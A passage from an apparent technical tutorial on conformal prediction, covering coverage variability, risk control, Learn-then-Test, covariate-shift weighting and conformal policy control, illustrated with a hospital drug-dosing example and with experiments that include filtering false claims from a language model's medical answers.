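which is at least $1-\alpha$ and less than $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. In the example it is 90.01%.

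This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise used as scores gives valid sets, though useless ones. A bad model therefore produces wide ranges instead of false guarantees. With fewer than nine calibration patients and a 90% target, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the set must include every possible answer.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

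The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, but the hospital has only one, and it will use the threshold from that set for every future patient. The share of those patients whose ranges contain the true level may therefore be higher or lower than 90%.

Its distribution is known exactly if the scores are continuous and the patients are independent draws from one population. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a patient's score is at most $s$. The threshold's coverage is then $F(\hat q)$. Whatever the model, the values $F(S_1),\dots,F(S_n)$ for the calibration scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and they are in the same order as the scores. The coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

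$$F(\hat q)\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

The table shows what this means for a 90% target.

| Calibration patients | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Coverage in the worst 5% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 2.96 points | 45% | below 84.8% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.95 points | 48% | below 88.4% |
| 10,000 | Beta(9001, 1000) | 0.30 points | 50% | below 89.5% |

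More calibration data bring the coverage closer to 90%, but it still falls short about half the time, as Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. How much this matters depends on the size of the shortfall. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes, and *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that about 96% of sets of that size give coverage between 88% and 92%. For a hospital with 2,000 patients a year, coverage of 88.4% means 232 misses instead of the 200 expected at 90%. Small calibration sets are riskier, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) warn in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* that a user who chooses 90% may get closer to 85%.

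*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that a finite test set adds its own random variation, so testing the threshold on new patients gives only a rough check. With 200 test patients, the observed coverage varies around the true coverage with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If the hospital observed 88% coverage, it couldn't tell whether the threshold was too low or the shortfall was due to chance.

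### Raising the threshold

The hospital can instead demand a training-conditional guarantee, which holds for most individual calibration sets. It chooses an error rate $\delta$ as well as a miss rate $\alpha$, and requires that the miss rate exceed $\alpha$ for at most a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that split conformal prediction meets this requirement if analysts raise the threshold slightly.

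Let $q^*$ be the ideal threshold, which a share $\alpha$ of all patients' scores exceed. The hospital's miss rate is too high only if its threshold is below $q^*$. For that to happen, at least $k$ of the calibration scores must be below $q^*$, so at most $n-k$ can be above it. Each score has probability $\alpha$ of being above $q^*$, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{miss rate}>\alpha)=\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le n-k\bigr).$$

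With $k=901$, this probability is the 48% in the table. The hospital raises $k$ until the probability is at most $\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$ it needs the 916th smallest score, which is the threshold the ordinary algorithm would use for a target of 91.5%. Analysts can also use the Beta distribution formula, which is equivalent.

Vovk also gives a simpler correction, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the target. That is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 patients and 12.2 with 100.

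| Calibration patients | Required coverage | Target with Hoeffding correction | Target with exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 90% | over 100% (vacuous) | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | over 100% (vacuous) | 98% |

If the target is above 100%, every set must include every possible answer. For 95% coverage, the Hoeffding correction needs more than 600 calibration patients to give a finite range, while the exact correction needs 59. With larger samples, the exact correction also widens the ranges less. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, raising the target from 90% to 91.5% makes the ranges about 5% wider, compared with 14% for the Hoeffding correction.

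Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the training-conditional guarantee needs independent patients, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024).

Full conformal prediction uses all the labelled cases for both training and calibration, refitting the model with each candidate answer for the new patient. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu found that their version gave more stable coverage than split conformal methods in image classification. But stable coverage isn't guaranteed for every score. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates construct a score for which, at a 90% target, nearly one large dataset in ten leads to coverage of zero. The average is still 90% because coverage is higher on the other datasets. In 2022, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* reported that no finite-sample results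 comparable to Vovk's were known for distribution-free methods other than split conformal. Later work has obtained some such results by assuming that the fitted model changes little when one case changes.

### Limiting a graded loss on average

A miss rate treats all errors the same, even though some are worse than others. Suppose another model lists the side effects each patient might have. The loss for a patient is the share of that patient's actual side effects missing from the list, and the hospital wants the expected loss to be at most 5%. Higher values of a setting $\lambda$ give longer lists. The loss is monotone, meaning it can't increase as $\lambda$ rises.

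Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction to such losses. For each $\lambda$, analysts compute the average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$ on the calibration patients, then choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n\hat R(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The added 1 is the largest possible loss, which would occur if the next patient's list missed everything. With 1,000 patients and a 5% limit, the average calibration loss can be at most 4.9%.

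*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) outlines the proof. If the analysts also knew the next patient's loss at every setting, they could choose the smallest $\lambda$ that kept the average loss over all $n+1$ patients within the limit. Since the next patient is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, that patient's expected loss would be within the limit too. The real rule uses the largest possible loss for the next patient, so it never chooses a shorter list than this hypothetical rule would. A longer list can't increase the loss, so the real rule's expected loss is also within the limit.

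The resulting guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 1,000 patients, the average calibration loss has a standard error of about 0.32 points, so the true expected loss would exceed 5% for roughly 38% of calibration sets.

### Limiting it with high probability

Risk-controlling prediction sets give a guarantee for most calibration sets instead. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. For each setting, analysts compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss, with error rate $\delta$. They start with the longest lists, shorten them for as long as the bound stays below the limit, and use the last setting that passes. The true expected loss of that setting is within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$.

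The analysts may check hundreds of settings, but they don't have to divide $\delta$ among them. Assume the expected loss changes smoothly with $\lambda$, and consider the setting where it equals the limit exactly. The analysts can end up with lists that are too short only if they passed this setting, and they passed it only if its bound was below the limit and therefore false. This bound is false with probability at most $\delta$, so the probability that the lists end up too short is also at most $\delta$.

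Any valid upper bound on a mean will work, and the choice affects how long the lists must be. The table continues the example with 1,000 patients, a 5% limit, $\delta=0.05$ and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Method | Highest average calibration loss allowed | Calibration sets for which the expected loss is within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 4.9% | no guaranteed share |
| Risk-controlling sets, betting bound | about 4.2% | at least 95% |
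| Risk-controlling sets, empirical Bernstein | 3.3% | at least 95% |
| Risk-controlling sets, Hoeffding | 1.1% | at least 95% |

In simulations, Bates and colleagues found that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting bound was the tightest for all the graded losses they tried, and they recommend it for any bounded loss that isn't yes-or-no. For yes-or-no losses they recommend the exact binomial bound, which is related to Vovk's exact correction. They also show that no useful finite-sample bound exists if losses can be arbitrarily large and nothing else is known about them.

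Bates and colleagues suggest roughly 1,000 calibration cases for a 10% limit, a few thousand for 1% and 10,000 for 0.1%. For yes-or-no harms, 10,000 is too optimistic, because at a rate of 1 in 1,000 only about ten patients would be harmed. Even if the bound is allowed to fail 10% of the time, as in their simulations, the exact upper bound would be about 54% higher than the observed rate.

### Losses that can rise and fall

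Omitting a severe reaction from a list is dangerous, but a longer list can also do harm if it names so many reactions that a doctor stops a drug the patient needs. If the hospital counts both as serious errors, the error rate may fall and then rise as the lists get longer. The argument for risk-controlling sets then fails, because a setting can pass correctly even though the next one is unsafe.

Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, treats each setting as a separate hypothesis test:

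1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, test the hypothesis that its expected loss is above the limit. The p-value measures how surprising the calibration losses would be if that were true.
3. Apply a correction for testing many settings, so that the chance of wrongly approving even one is at most $\delta$.
4. Choose any approved setting, for instance the one with the shortest lists.

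The simplest correction, also used for the 20 dosing rules, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 settings and $\delta=0.05$, each needs a p-value of 0.25% or lower. Alternatively, the analysts can fix an order in advance, test each setting at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe setting can then be approved only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

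The p-values come from the bounds on a mean. For the empirical Bernstein bound, the p-value is the smallest value of the bound's error rate at which the bound would fall to the limit. For betting, it is the starting money divided by the final money in the game against the limit. Suppose the limit is 3% and, at one setting, 10 of the 1,000 calibration patients had a serious error.

| Method | p-value | Passes alone at 5% | Passes as one of 20 at 0.25% |
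|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 45% | no | no |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.2% | yes | no |
| Betting with a stake of 0.5 | 0.03% | yes | yes |
| Exact binomial | 0.002% | yes | yes |

The betting bound needs this correction too. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) points out that the bound is valid at any one setting but not at all settings simultaneously. Analysts therefore can't plot the uncorrected bound for every list length and pick the best trade-off between omissions and false alarms.

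Prinster and colleagues extended conformal risk control to losses that aren't monotone. Their method starts at the safest setting and stops before the first one whose adjusted average loss exceeds the limit. The guarantee is still for the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets. It requires that the losses change smoothly with the setting and that the chosen setting be stable when one calibration case changes. They used the method to limit the share of false claims in a language model's answers to medical questions. A team that wants a guarantee for most calibration sets would still need Learn-then-Test.

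### Failures that an average hides

All these guarantees average over patients. Suppose 90% of the hospital's patients have healthy kidneys, and the model's errors in predicting their drug levels are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 milligram per litre. The other 10% have kidney disease, and the model's errors for them have a standard deviation of 3. With a very large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold is about 1.93. The ranges then contain the true level for 94.7% of patients with healthy kidneys but only 48% of those with kidney disease.

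Vovk's correction barely helps here because it only protects against an unlucky calibration set. Raising the target to 91.5% increases coverage for patients with kidney disease to about 51%.

If the hospital knows which patients have kidney disease, it can calibrate each group separately. The threshold becomes 1.64 for patients with healthy kidneys, who get narrower ranges than before, and 4.93 for patients with kidney disease. Both groups get 90% coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe a general version called Mondrian conformal prediction, which works for any fixed division of cases into groups.

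The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration data. Of 1,000 patients, only about 100 have kidney disease, so their coverage would vary with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. To guarantee 90% coverage for this group with $\delta=0.05$, the hospital would have to use the 96th smallest of 100 scores. If it had ten groups of 100 and wanted all ten guarantees to hold at once, it could divide $\delta$ by ten and use the 98th smallest score in each.

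Groups can also depend on the true outcome. A hospital might require that when a patient has a severe reaction, the model's prediction set includes "severe reaction" at least 95% of the time. To decide whether to include it, analysts compare its score with those of past patients who had severe reactions. They need at least 19 such patients before they can exclude "severe reaction" from any set. If only ten of the 1,000 calibration patients had severe reactions, every new patient's set would include it, and the warning would carry no information.

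### Why coverage for every patient is impossible

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for patients with any given combination of measurements. Building on work by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution when the measurements are continuous. If the outcome is a number, any method with this guarantee must give an infinitely wide range at least 90% of the time.

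To see why, suppose a patient's weight, age and blood pressure are measured so precisely that no one in the data matches exactly. Suppose also that a second hospital is identical to the first, except that a small share $\varepsilon$ of its patients have exactly these measurements and a drug level of 1,000. A method that works for every distribution must include 1,000 in this patient's range at least 90% of the time at the second hospital. But the two hospitals' datasets differ with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$. The method must therefore include 1,000 about as often at the first hospital, and the same argument applies to any other number.

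A method can formally meet the requirement without using the data, by reporting every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) make the related point in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that uninformative sets can also satisfy guarantees on long-run average coverage.

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, without naming the groups in advance. The hospital can meet this by setting an overall target of 99%, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 10%. In the kidney example, this raises the threshold for everyone to about 4.93, three times what patients with healthy kidneys need. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove a lower bound on the average width of the ranges. It implies that when the score already fits the data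 well, no distribution-free method can make the ranges much narrower on average.

### Approximate remedies

Since an exact guarantee is out of reach, recent methods aim for coverage that is approximately right for each patient and improves with more data. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides these methods into two types. The first type changes the score, for example by dividing each error by the error size a second model predicts for that patient, or by starting with a model that predicts a range and using conformal prediction to adjust its ends. The second type keeps the score and changes the threshold, for example by giving more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new one.

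In the kidney example, dividing by the true standard deviations would give 90% coverage in both groups. If the second model estimated a standard deviation of 2 instead of 3 for patients with kidney disease, their coverage would be about 75%. That is much better than 48%, and the hospital wouldn't have had to define the groups. But overall coverage would still be 90%, so the hospital couldn't tell from it that coverage was too low for patients with kidney disease.

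Min and colleagues split the error in a patient's coverage into three parts: errors in learning the score, error from the limited calibration data, and the mismatch between the threshold used and the one that this patient needs. The mismatch can remain even with a perfectly learned score. Weighting similar patients more heavily reduces it, but the threshold then depends mainly on fewer patients and is less certain. Some versions of this weighting also lose the overall 90% guarantee, although a randomised version keeps it.

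Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage in each known group on fresh data and reporting the lowest figure. The hospital should allow for chance when it reads that figure. If there are 20 groups of 50 test patients each, and true coverage is exactly 90% in every group, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will show 82% or less.

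## Conformal guarantees when deployment changes the data

The conformal guarantees described so far assume that future patients resemble the calibration patients. Suppose the hospital in the kidney example opens a kidney clinic, and the share of its patients with kidney disease rises from 10% to 50%. The old threshold of 1.93 still covers about 95% of patients with healthy kidneys and 48% of those with kidney disease, but overall coverage falls from 90% to 71%.

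This is covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but patients with the same measurements respond as before. A hospital that knows how the mix has changed can correct for it.

### Weighting the calibration scores

The correction uses the likelihood ratio $v(x)$, which is how much more common patients with measurements $x$ are at deployment than in the calibration data. It is 5 for patients with kidney disease and 0.56 for the rest. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, counts each calibration score in proportion to its patient's ratio. For a new patient with measurements $x$, the threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

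$$\frac{\sum_{i} v(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\le t\}}{\sum_{i} v(x_i)+v(x)}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The extra $v(x)$ in the denominator stands for the new patient, whose unknown score counts as infinitely large. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold rises to about 3.85 and overall coverage returns to 90%. That 90% is still an average over patients, with nearly 100% coverage for those with healthy kidneys and 80% for those with kidney disease.

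In ordinary conformal prediction, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. After the shift, a patient with kidney disease is nine times as likely to be the new patient as one with healthy kidneys, and the weights account for this. The argument works only if the ratio is finite and known exactly, and it fails if something missing from the records changes how patients respond. A very large ratio also makes the prediction set useless. With 1,000 calibration patients and a 90% target, a new patient whose ratio is above about 111 gets a set containing every possible answer.

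The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. In Pournaderi's simulations, the weighted threshold gave too little coverage for about half of them.

### A certificate for one calibration set

Pournaderi fixes this by raising the target coverage from $1-\alpha$ to $\beta=1-\alpha+\gamma$. The margin $\gamma$ is large enough that the deployment miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. The method also leaves out the new patient's weight, so every patient gets the same threshold.

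Let $q$ be the ideal threshold, the one with a deployment miss rate of exactly $\alpha$. The hospital's threshold can fall below $q$ only if the calibration scores below $q$ carry at least a share $\beta$ of the total weight. In that case, the average of

$$U_i=v(x_i)\bigl(\mathbf 1\{S_i<q\}-\beta\bigr)$$

is at least zero. But the true mean of $U_i$ is $-\gamma$, so the threshold is too low only if an average of independent, bounded quantities exceeds its mean by at least $\gamma$. The inequalities of Hoeffding and Bernstein limit how often that happens.

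With $m$ calibration patients and a largest ratio of $B$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. If the miss rate and error rate are both 5% and $B=4$, the margin is below 5 points only with at least 9,600 calibration patients, 16 times the roughly 600 needed without any shift. With fewer patients, the ranges are infinite and the certificate is vacuous. Bernstein's inequality reduces the requirement at $B=4$ to 1,100. These sample sizes only make the ranges finite, and making them narrow takes considerably more data.

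Both figures depend on the largest ratio, even if it applies to very few patients. Pournaderi's main result replaces it in the leading term with an average. The variance that determines the margin is at most

$$\sigma^2=\alpha^2K^2+\alpha(1-2\alpha)\,T,$$

where $K^2$ is the average ratio among deployment patients, and $T$ is the average among the share $\alpha$ of them with the largest ratios. At the ideal threshold, the misses make up a share $\alpha$ of deployment patients. In the worst case they are the patients with the largest ratios, and $T$ is the average for exactly that group.

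In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the test data. The ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. At a 5% miss rate, the tail average $T$ includes the whole subgroup and about four times as many other patients, so it is only 5.2. A sample of 5,000 calibration patients counts as about 240 under a bound based on the largest ratio and about 960 under one based on the tail average.

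For those 5,000 patients and a 5% error rate, the formula with the tail average gives a margin of 1.7 points, so the hospital would use a target of 96.7%. Bernstein's inequality with the largest ratio gives a margin of more than 5 points, which is vacuous because the target would exceed 100%. The largest ratio still appears in the full formula, but in a term that shrinks faster as the calibration set grows.

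Part of the penalty is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that for any method that sets a single threshold, some score distributions make coverage miss the target by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{K^2\alpha(1-\alpha)/m}$ at least a quarter of the time. In the subgroup example $K^2$ is only 1.2, so this minimum is close to what it would be without a shift. It is not known whether any method can avoid the additional penalty from the tail average.

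### Other ways to use the same ratios

Rejection sampling discards calibration patients so that the rest resemble deployment patients. Sangdon Park and colleagues' method keeps each patient with probability $v(x_i)/B$, then applies the exact binomial correction to the patients kept. That correction is tighter than Bernstein's inequality, but in the subgroup example the method keeps only about one patient in 21.

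It also makes the result depend on chance. Pournaderi reran it 300 times on one calibration set of 5,000 from the subgroup example. True coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, and the widths ranged from 0.84 to 1.27 times the width from the weighted threshold.

Importance-weighted Learn-then-Test keeps every patient and multiplies each miss by that patient's ratio, so the average estimates the deployment miss rate. It then tests thresholds from the largest down and stops at the first failure. The weighted losses can be as large as $B$, so the test is conservative when $B$ is large.

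Clipping replaces every ratio above some level with that level. Capping large values kept a lower bound on returns valid, but here it underweights misses in the subgroup, so the hospital must subtract an allowance from its permitted miss rate. In the subgroup example, clipping at 1 cuts the largest ratio from 21 to about 1 and requires an allowance of 1 percentage point, which lowers the permitted miss rate from 5% to 4%. The hospital can choose the clipping level before it sees any outcomes.

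The table shows how much wider the ranges were than those from the plain weighted threshold in Pournaderi's simulations of this example. The plain threshold has no guarantee for individual calibration sets. The miss rate and error rate are both 5%. The weighted threshold uses Bentkus's inequality, which gave a slightly smaller margin than Bernstein's.

| Method | 2,000 patients | 5,000 patients | 20,000 patients |
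|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted threshold with certificate | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Rejection sampling | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| Rejection sampling, clipped | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Learn-then-Test, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 57% | 27% | 11% |
| Learn-then-Test, empirical Bernstein | vacuous | 44% | 9% |
| No weights, allowance for the shift | 12% | 9% | 7% |

The method in the last row ignores the ratios and subtracts 1 percentage point from the permitted miss rate, because the shift can change the miss rate by at most that much. With up to 5,000 patients, this simple method does as well as any other. It is useless for a large shift, because the amount subtracted would use up the whole 5%.

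The ranking also depends on how many patients have large ratios. On four real datasets with artificial shifts, the tail average was at least about half the largest ratio, and clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest valid ranges. The simulations didn't include the betting version of Learn-then-Test, which its developers prefer.

### What the hospital must know in advance

Every weighted method in the table needs the ratio for each calibration patient and a limit $B$ that no ratio exceeds. The largest ratio in the data can't be used as $B$, because a rarer patient could have a larger one. Rejection sampling needs only these two inputs. The certificate for the weighted threshold also needs $K^2$ and $T$, and the version with Bentkus's inequality needs the ratio at the edge of the tail. Clipping needs the size of its allowance.

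If the hospital knows the ratio function, it can bound these averages using old records without outcomes. Pournaderi applies the empirical Bernstein bound to such records and reserves part of the error rate for it. This widens the ranges more when a subgroup is rare. In the subgroup example with 5,000 calibration patients, the ranges are 29% wider than the plain ones if the hospital has 10,000 unlabelled records, and 10% wider if it knows the averages exactly. The method uses half of those records to choose settings, and the other half contain only 2.5 members of the subgroup on average. With a million records, the ranges are 13% wider than the plain ones.

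### When the ratio is an estimate

Hospitals rarely know the ratio function. They can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old patient records from new ones, then converting its predicted odds into ratios. The classifier doesn't need patient outcomes, but errors in the ratios can invalidate the guarantee.

If the hospital believes that 30% of the clinic's patients have kidney disease when the true figure is 50%, it will set the threshold at about 2.95 instead of 3.85. Coverage will be 84% instead of 90%, and more calibration data won't help.

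Pournaderi proves that, with estimated ratios and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the miss rate is at most $\alpha+\Delta+\gamma$ for most calibration sets. The estimated ratios give an estimate of the share of deployment patients below any threshold, and $\Delta$ is the largest error in that estimate over all thresholds. The hospital can't calculate $\Delta$, because the calibration data look the same whether the estimated ratios are right or wrong.

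$\Delta$ can be much smaller than the errors in the ratios suggest, because only errors related to the scores affect it. In a simulation where the largest true ratio was 4.07, Pournaderi fitted a logistic regression to 250 old and 250 new records. The general bound on $\Delta$ was 5.8 points, but $\Delta$ was actually about 0.3 points. But the regression had the correct form, which a hospital can't assume of its own model. Kernel density estimation, a more flexible method, gave the same small $\Delta$ with 1,000 records of each kind, but its largest estimated ratio was 36. The resulting margin of 20 points exceeded the permitted miss rate of 10%, so the certificate was vacuous.

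The full guarantee still holds if the hospital has reliable lower and upper limits for every ratio. At each candidate threshold, it uses the lower limits for patients whose scores are at or below the threshold and the upper limits for the rest. This can only raise the final threshold, so uncertainty about the ratios widens the ranges but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

### Predicting one outcome under a new rule

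A new dosing rule also changes the data, even if the patient population stays the same. Off-policy evaluation bounds the new rule's average outcome, while conformal off-policy prediction gives a range for the next patient's outcome. With a million records, the hospital might know the average length of stay to within an hour, but the 90% range for one patient could still be 3 to 20 days.

The hospital doesn't know the next patient's dose when it makes its prediction, which complicates the weighting. The usual form of weighted conformal prediction uses how much more likely each outcome is under the new rule for a patient with given measurements, which depends on how patients respond to each dose. A 2022 method by Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq and colleagues estimates this change in likelihood with a model of the outcomes.

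*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) uses rejection sampling instead. A contextual bandit is a problem with one decision per case, such as a single dose per patient. In the earlier dosing example, the importance weights are 4 for the high dose and ¼ for the low dose. The method keeps each record with probability equal to its weight divided by 4. From 1,000 records, it keeps all 200 high-dose patients and about 50 of the 800 low-dose patients. Of those 250, 80% had the high dose, the same share as under the new rule.

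The hospital uses half of these 250 to train a model that predicts a range for each patient, and the other half to calibrate it. For 90% coverage with at most a 5% chance of falling short, the exact correction sets the threshold at the 119th smallest of the 125 calibration scores. If the old rule's action probabilities are known, this guarantee holds at any sample size, and for most datasets rather than only on average over them.

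Pournaderi's weighted threshold should also work here if the input is the patient's measurements and dose together. But 80% of patients under the new rule have the largest ratio, so the tail average is also 4, and rejection sampling is likely to give narrower ranges.

If the hospital has to estimate the old rule, the permitted miss rate grows by the average error in the estimated weights, which is unknown. Wan and colleagues also derive an explicit allowance for this error, assuming the old rule is one of a finite list of candidates. With 100 candidates, a largest weight of 4 and a 5% chance that the allowance itself fails, the allowance is 99 percentage points if the rule is estimated from 1,000 records, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 9.7 million. The formula is valid for finite samples, but it is mainly useful for showing that the error approaches zero as the number of records grows.

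In simulations with 2,000 records and an 80% coverage target, Wan and colleagues used neural networks to estimate the old policy. The outcome-model method generally had too little coverage because its model had the wrong form. The rejection-sampling method reached 80% in most runs, and its ranges widened only moderately when the error rate was cut to 1%.

### Longer and endless treatments

Wan and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work. Applying their rejection sampling to whole trajectories would preserve the finite-sample guarantee, but the weights would multiply across decisions, as they do in importance weighting. With ten doses and a largest weight of 4 per dose, it would accept about one trajectory in a million. An earlier method by Yingying Zhang and colleagues keeps the cases whose logged actions match those of a specially designed policy. It handles sequences, but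 only when the set of possible actions is limited.

Treatment for a chronic disease may have no fixed end, so the product of weights can grow without limit. Discounting makes a finite-sample guarantee possible. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 10% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 10, and the rewards after the 44th decision add less than 0.1. The hospital can predict a range for the first 44 decisions and add 0.1 to its upper end. But even if no dose is more than 1.1 times as likely under the new rule as under the old one, the weight after 44 decisions can reach 66, so rejection sampling could keep as few as one trajectory in 66.

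Marginalised weights avoid this product when estimating the average total reward, because this is the sum of the average rewards at each step. They don't give the distribution of one patient's total, which also depends on how rewards at different steps vary together. A method that models this distribution can handle longer treatments, but its guarantee depends on the model.

### Why the same data can't choose the policy

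So far the hospital has fixed the new rule in advance. If it instead estimates the harm rates of several candidates from its logs and chooses the most ambitious one that appears safe, it has the same problem as when it picked the best of 20 dosing rules. If 20 candidates are all unsafe and each independently has a 5% chance of appearing safe, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear safe.

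A conformal guarantee for each candidate policy doesn't solve this. The weights account for how the next patient differs from the calibration patients under a policy chosen without looking at the calibration outcomes. If the policy depends on which calibration patients had reactions, so does the next patient's treatment, and the weights don't account for that. Prinster and colleagues call earlier conformal methods descriptive because they give valid sets for a fixed policy but can't be used to select one.

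### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues make the choice part of the calibration. Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose true risk must be within the limit, and an optimised policy $\pi_1$ that may be unsafe. It mixes them by limiting how much more likely any action can become:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\bigl(\pi_1(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr).$$

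A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a large one gives the optimised policy. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Collect data with the safe policy. Train the optimised policy on one part and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Starting with the smallest $\beta$, compute each calibration case's weight $w_i$, its probability under the mixed policy divided by its probability under the safe one.
3. Compute the weighted average loss, including one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.
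4. Increase $\beta$ until just before this average first exceeds the limit.
5. At deployment, draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_1)$. After a rejection, draw again.

In the dosing example, suppose 12 of the 200 high-dose patients and 8 of the 800 low-dose patients had severe reactions, and the limit is 3%.

| Limit $\beta$ | Share given the high dose | Adjusted reaction rate |
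|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (safe policy) | 20% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.8% |
| 0.57 | 36% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 3.7% |
| 4 (optimised policy) | 80% | 5.4% |

The hospital would choose 0.57. It would accept every low dose the optimised policy proposes and 14% of the high doses. This method gives the high dose to 36% of patients instead of 20%, whereas certifying only the optimised policy would have led to a refusal.

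For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\epsilon.$$

The stability term $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration case replaces another. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the guarantee for a 3% limit weakens to about 4%. In the dosing example, one fewer reaction among the high-dose patients would raise $\beta$ from 0.57 to 0.67, a change of 17%. Most replacements involve patients without reactions and barely change $\beta$, so the average is much smaller. But the hospital can only estimate $\epsilon$, because it depends on the unknown population.

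The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and assumes the weights are exact. After several rounds of improvement, the data come from several policies, and exact weights would take too long to compute. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating the old data as draws from a single mixture of past policies. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample, so their estimate can be too low.

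### Three experiments

The first experiment tests the underlying extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise and fall, without any change of policy. It uses about 5,000 medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer. The method removes claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those that remain. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, each on 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims stayed within every limit, and the method kept at least as many true claims as Learn-then-Test and an older version of conformal risk control. The guarantee covers claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled false, so it doesn't account for labelling errors.

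The second experiment applies policy control to active learning, where an algorithm chooses which records to learn from next. The datasets cover robot arm movements (8,192 records), aircraft wing noise (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). The algorithm started with 48 records and chose ten more, preferring those where its predictions were least certain. Prinster and colleagues labelled some records, mostly unusual ones, as infeasible and set a 20% limit on choosing them. The method stayed within this limit on all three datasets, and its predictions were sometimes more accurate than without the limit.

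In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates protein design. A sequence is infeasible if it contains certain pairs of neighbouring symbols. Over 20 rounds of training without control, the infeasible share rose above 80%. Policy control kept it near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the sequences were slightly better than without control, probably because fewer attempts were wasted. These limits are far looser than a hospital would accept for severe harm. With a 1% limit, a few bad cases could determine the choice of $\beta$, making stability harder to achieve.

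### Using a few outcomes from deployment

When nobody knows how the patients have changed, or when their responses have changed too, the hospital needs outcomes from deployment. It can measure drug levels in a random sample of new patients and count how many fall outside the predicted ranges.

If the threshold was fixed before the audit, the exact binomial bound applies without any likelihood ratio. At a 5% error rate, the hospital can certify 90% coverage with 29 audited patients and no misses, or 46 and one miss. It can still use estimated ratios to choose the threshold. If the estimates are poor, the threshold will probably fail the audit, and the chance of certifying one with less than 90% coverage is still at most 5%. To test several thresholds on the same audit, the hospital can start with the largest and stop at the first failure, as in Learn-then-Test.

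Small audits reject many good thresholds. A threshold with true coverage of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing an audit of 29 patients. An audit of 200 patients allows 12 misses, and the same threshold then has about an 80% chance of passing.

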